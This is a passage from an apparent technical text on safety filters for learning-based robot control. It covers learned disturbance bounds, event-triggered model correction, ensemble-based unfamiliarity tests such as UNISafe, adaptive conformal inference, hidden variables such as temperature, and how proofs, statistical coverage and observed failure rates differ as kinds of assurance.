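| Hidden variable | Hot brakes are weaker, but no sensor measures their temperature | Add a sensor, or estimate the temperature from past braking |

Different errors in the model need different remedies. A range measured on dry roads may be wrong in snow, and a thousand more runs with the same sensors might not show that the brakes were hot.

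### Errors with a known bound

To plan for the worst value of a disturbance w, engineers have to choose a range for w. If it is too wide, the filter forbids safe states, and if it is too narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real machine. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let the robot learn the range while it works. They treat everything the model leaves out as an unknown but fixed function of the state, w(x):

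1. The program starts with a cautious range for w(x) and calculates the safe set for the worst value in it.
2. The robot practises its task, and the filter takes over at the edge of the safe set.
3. A Gaussian process estimates w(x) from the robot's measured motion, with an uncertainty for each state. The program uses this to set a new range and recalculates the safe set.
4. The program keeps comparing new measurements with the range. If they cast doubt on it, the filter intervenes even inside the safe set.

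If measurements narrow the estimated range of the car's braking deceleration from 3–5 metres per second squared to 4.5–5, the worst-case stopping distance from 10 metres per second falls from 16.7 metres to 11.1. The range stays wide on a stretch of road where the car has never braked.

The range also has to remain correct between measurements. Fisac and colleagues prove that it does for at least

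Δt = s / ((L₁ + L₂)·C),

where s is how far the true w lies inside the edge of the range, L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly w and the range vary from state to state, and C limits how quickly the state can change. Suppose the true braking strength is 0.5 inside the edge, L₁ + L₂ is 0.1 per metre, and the car covers at most 10 metres per second. The range is then reliable for at least half a second. A patch of ice with a sharp edge breaks the assumption behind this, because braking strength changes almost at once.

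Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor that learned by trial and error to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor never crashed while learning, even though the safety calculation treated it as a simple point mass. They then switched on a fan, which pushed the quadrotor in a way it had not experienced before. Without the check in step 4, the quadrotor could hit the ground even though the filter already allowed for disturbances. With the check, it moved away from the disturbed air. Both the Gaussian process and the safe-set calculation become very computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

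In *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, Knödler (2025) lets engineers pick any fallback policy, such as full braking, instead of searching for the best safety policy. They then use the smallest margin the fallback would leave under the worst disturbance as a barrier function. If full braking slows the robot by between 3 and 5 metres per second squared, that margin is d − v²/6, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the robot's speed. Knödler tested a practical approximation on a quadcopter and treated the model's errors as disturbances. A fallback that brakes only gently would make many safe states look unsafe.

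Plausible errors are harder to identify in a world model, because most small changes to a latent state don't correspond to anything that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy limit the disturbance to predictions that resemble the training data and use conformal prediction to set its size. When they replaced their measure of similarity with ordinary distance between latent states, the filter guarded against impossible events and could become much too cautious.

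### Updating the model when the sensors disagree

Learning an accurate model takes time, and the dynamics may change in the meantime. *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2021) proposed using a simple model and correcting it whenever it drifts too far from the measurements. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Toward model-free safety-critical control with humans in the loop*, extend this idea to traffic that includes human drivers. The robot treats each driver as a black box and measures only how their car moves:

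1. The program measures the positions and speeds of the robot and the other cars, and how fast these are changing.
2. It resets the model to the robot's measured state and corrects the model's predicted rate of change by the error it has just observed.
3. It sets limits on how far the model may drift from the measurements, how far the robot may move from its current state, and how the other cars may move.
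4. It finds an action that satisfies the barrier condition for the worst combination within those limits.
5. The robot holds this action until one of the limits is about to be reached, or until the command starts to affect the safety margin in the opposite direction. The program then returns to step 1.

Suppose the model expects full braking to slow the car by 5 metres per second each second, but the sensors measure only 3. The program adds 2 to the predicted change in speed, which becomes 2 − 5u, where u is the braking command and equals 1 at full braking. The corrected model is right at full braking, but at half braking it predicts that the car slows by 0.5 when it actually slows by 1.5, so a change of command may soon trigger another update. Xiao and colleagues leave correcting the effect of the command itself to later work.

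They prove that the robot stays safe between updates even though its true dynamics are unknown. The proof requires several things:

- Engineers know how directly the command affects each part of the state. For example, acceleration changes the position only by way of the speed.
- The sensors measure the required states and rates of change, with errors of known size.
- At every update, the robot has a permitted action that satisfies the condition in step 4.

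Human drivers can easily violate the last requirement. Suppose the robot car is travelling at 20 metres per second and someone pulls in 5 metres ahead at a steady 10 metres per second. Even with strong brakes, the robot needs a 10-metre gap to slow to their speed. The sudden change triggers an update, but no action can prevent the collision.

In one simulation, two automated cars merged from different roads, and the second had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the first. The cars' response to commands varied randomly by up to 10 per cent, and the changes in their positions and speeds also contained errors. A program that recalculated every 0.02 seconds with an uncorrected model failed to maintain the required gap. The event-triggered program maintained it but was overly cautious near the merging point. Tighter limits in step 3 reduce this caution but require more frequent updates.

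Each worst-case calculation in the simulation took about 0.03 seconds, and choosing the action took up to 0.01 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels up to about 0.8 metres in those 0.04 seconds, so a real system would have to allow for the delay.

*Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) uses new measurements to update a Gaussian process model of the dynamics when safety requires a better one. It assumes that engineers know the basic structure of the dynamics and that the unknown parts vary smoothly.

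### What missing data does to a filter

Nakamura and colleagues tested what happens when a world model's training data leaves out one of the robot's actions. Their simulated car moved at a constant 1 metre per second and had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. It could drive straight or turn either way, but they trained one world model only on runs in which it went straight or turned left. The resulting filter wrongly marked states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle, because it could not predict that manoeuvre.

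Missing data can also make a filter too permissive. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training runs never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the real car drive in.

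A safety filter that uses a learned dynamics model tends to be too cautious when the training data lack ways of escaping danger, and it tends to miss dangers when the data lack failures.

Recording some right turns would fix the first model. It is much harder to record every way a tower of wooden blocks can fall, so a robot that handles such a tower also needs to recognise when its predictions are unreliable.

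### Measuring unfamiliarity

Seo and colleagues added such a test to the latent safety filter and called the result UNISafe. Besides the world model, they trained five small neural networks (ten for a simulated car) to predict the next latent state. The networks learned from the same data but started from different random settings. As in ThriftyDAgger, disagreement among them suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

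Disagreement alone isn't a good measure, because some events are unpredictable even when the data are plentiful. Each network therefore predicts a range of outcomes, and the program calculates

D = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy that measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range, the two terms are equal and D is zero. Suppose two networks predict positions 2 metres apart. If each gives its own prediction a standard deviation of 1 metre, D is 0.38. If each gives 4 metres, the two ranges largely overlap and D is only 0.03.

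The program then needs a threshold ε above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction on runs that they had kept out of the training. For a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it, they used 30 such runs:

1. For each run, they found the value that D stayed below in 90 per cent of the steps.
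2. They ranked the 30 results from lowest to highest.
3. They set ε to the 28th, which is 0.9 × 31 rounded up.

This guarantees, with at least 90 per cent probability, that a new run of the same kind will have D at or below ε in at least 90 per cent of its steps. The guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar situations the test misses, because the data contain no examples of those situations to calibrate on.

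### Making unfamiliarity part of the constraint

UNISafe treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure, just like a visible one. With ℓ(z) for the score from the labelled images, the new safety margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − D) },

where the positive number κ sets the weight of the second term. The margin is negative if the image shows a failure or if D exceeds ε. The program learns the safety value function from this margin in the usual way, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer stay in familiar territory.

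In one test with the simulated car, all 1,000 training runs were safe, so none of the training data came from the forbidden area. The filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states and accepted 93 per cent of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold ε by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43 per cent of the unsafe states.

They then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions:

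| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without an unfamiliarity test | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe, using D | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating noise from ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version in the last row failed slightly less often than the one using D, but it often stopped the arm from finishing. UNISafe with D also intervened 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary latent filter. An operator might find such frequent intervention hard to accept, but the test did not include one.

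A person steered the real arm in the Jenga test. The filter let them tilt a block and work it loose, but corrected erratic movements that might have toppled the tower. Seo and colleagues also replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

### When to stop and call a person

The filter can steer back to familiar territory only if it has a familiar action available. Seo and colleagues therefore added a rule for stopping:

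- If the predicted result of the operator's command is safe and familiar, the robot carries it out.
- If not, the safety policy takes over, provided that D for its own action is at most ε.
- If even the safety policy's action is unfamiliar, the robot halts and asks for help.

In the Jenga test, the filter still worked when the target block was a new colour, because the predictions remained reliable. When the camera image differed much more from the training data, the robot halted.

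This rule makes sense for an arm that can stand still beside a tower. Like ThriftyDAgger's rule, it ignores how long a person takes to respond, so a car would need to call for help earlier, while it still had a familiar way to slow down and wait.

### When all the predictions agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement, D, stayed low there because they all predicted the old speed. In the paper's example, the ordinary latent filter and UNISafe both let the car hit an obstacle.

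*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold at which the filter takes over, based on errors observed while the robot works. Cao and Bansal tested a filter of this kind, which checks whether its safety values are consistent with each other. It also failed in the slippery area, because values learned from one wrong model can still be consistent with each other.

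Their own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next:

1. The error is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one computed from the new image.
2. From recent errors, the program chooses a radius around its next prediction that should contain the true latent state.
3. It uses the lowest safety value within that radius to decide whether to take over.

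The radius adapts to the share of errors that fall outside it. Let α be the share the engineers accept, and α_t the share the program currently aims for. After each step,

α_(t+1) = α_t + η·(α − m),

where m is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't, and η sets how fast the program adapts. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which enlarges the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so over a long run about one error in ten exceeds the radius. In the slippery area, the errors grew, the radius increased, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

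That long-run result holds for any data if the radius has no upper limit. A very large radius would include latent states that make no physical sense, so Cao and Bansal cap it using recorded runs. Their guarantee for the capped version assumes that the new run resembles those runs. It is also weak for short runs. If α is 0.1, η is 0.05 and the cap allows for another 10 per cent of errors, the guaranteed upper limit on misses is 39 per cent of steps in a run of 100 steps and 22 per cent in a run of 1,000.

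The program can't measure an error before it happens. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second when it first reaches ice, 10 metres from the wall, the measurement will show that the model is wrong too late to keep the car from hitting the wall.

### A variable that the camera does not show

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) investigated why the camera-only filter usually left the pan of wax on the heat. They first simulated a vehicle on a hot plate. The camera image showed burns only after the vehicle had left the plate, so the safety policy learned to keep the vehicle on the plate. When the world model also received infrared images, which showed the temperature, the policy drove off the plate before the vehicle overheated.

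In a related failure, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, so the safety policy didn't learn to lift it.

Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before relying on such a filter. It estimates how much of the uncertainty about the safety label Y an image X removes:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

A value of 0 means that the image removes none of the uncertainty about safety, and 1 means that it removes all of it. For the pan, the estimated values were 0.22 for ordinary images and 0.80 for infrared ones. A simple classifier's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe images, differed much less, at 87 per cent for ordinary images and 97 per cent for infrared ones. Accuracy can be high while much of the uncertainty remains. If safe and unsafe images are equally common, for example, a classifier that is always 90 per cent sure and is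 right 90 per cent of the time removes only about half of the uncertainty.

The remedy needs an infrared camera only during training. The world model receives ordinary images but has to predict the infrared ones as well. A robot trained this way lifted the pan in all 20 trials with only its ordinary camera. Each image contained no more information than before, but the model had learned how temperature changes over time and could estimate it from the recent past.

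The temperature estimate was rough, so the robot often lifted the pan earlier than necessary. With an infrared camera, it lifted the pan just before the limit. A model that estimates temperature from recent events could also be badly wrong if someone replaced the hotplate with a stronger one.

The unfamiliarity test might not detect a hidden variable. If the same image sometimes leads to overheating and sometimes doesn't, all the networks can learn to predict both outcomes, so they agree and D is low. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter ignores this kind of uncertainty and considers only the average outcome.

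### Proofs, coverage and failure rates

These methods offer three kinds of assurance. A proof, like that of Xiao and colleagues, shows that the robot can't fail if certain assumptions are true. Statistical coverage, as in UNISafe, is how often a test will be right on new data that resemble the calibration data. An observed failure rate is how often the whole system failed in a particular set of trials.

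A proof is the strongest of the three when its assumptions can be checked. For example, engineers can measure whether full braking ever slows the car by less than 3 metres per second each second. But people can change the quantities the proof relies on. A driver who fills the car with heavy luggage may weaken the braking below the assumed range, and then the proof for the empty car no longer applies.

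Coverage applies to one component, so a correct threshold for D doesn't guarantee that the safety policy will save the tower. Coverage also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could be swapped without changing the probabilities. A safety filter can break this assumption if it makes people bolder, as it did in the experiment by Broad and colleagues.

Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of dangers on slow approaches to a wall but only 60 per cent on fast ones. If 2 per cent of approaches in the calibration runs are fast, the test detects 94 per cent of dangers overall, assuming both kinds of approach are equally likely to be dangerous. If drivers who trust the filter make half their approaches fast, the overall rate falls to 78 per cent, although the test hasn't changed.

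An observed failure rate covers all the components together, including errors nobody has thought of, but a small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of it. A robot that fails in 14 per cent of trials would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, as the robot with the pan did. The rate also depends on what the person or program does during the trials. In the pan experiment, a program held the pan still over the heat, and each trial ended once the robot had lifted it safely. An impatient cook might push the pan straight back down, which the trials didn't test.

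The robot can keep learning as people's behaviour changes. Knödler points out that models of pedestrians trained on general data may not fit the people around a particular robot, and describes a program that keeps training on the pedestrians the robot meets. The program also retrains on selected earlier examples so that it doesn't lose what it had learned. This improved predictions more than training on the new data alone. But a threshold calibrated for the old predictions may be wrong for the new ones, so engineers would have to recalibrate it using runs in which people were already working with the updated filter.
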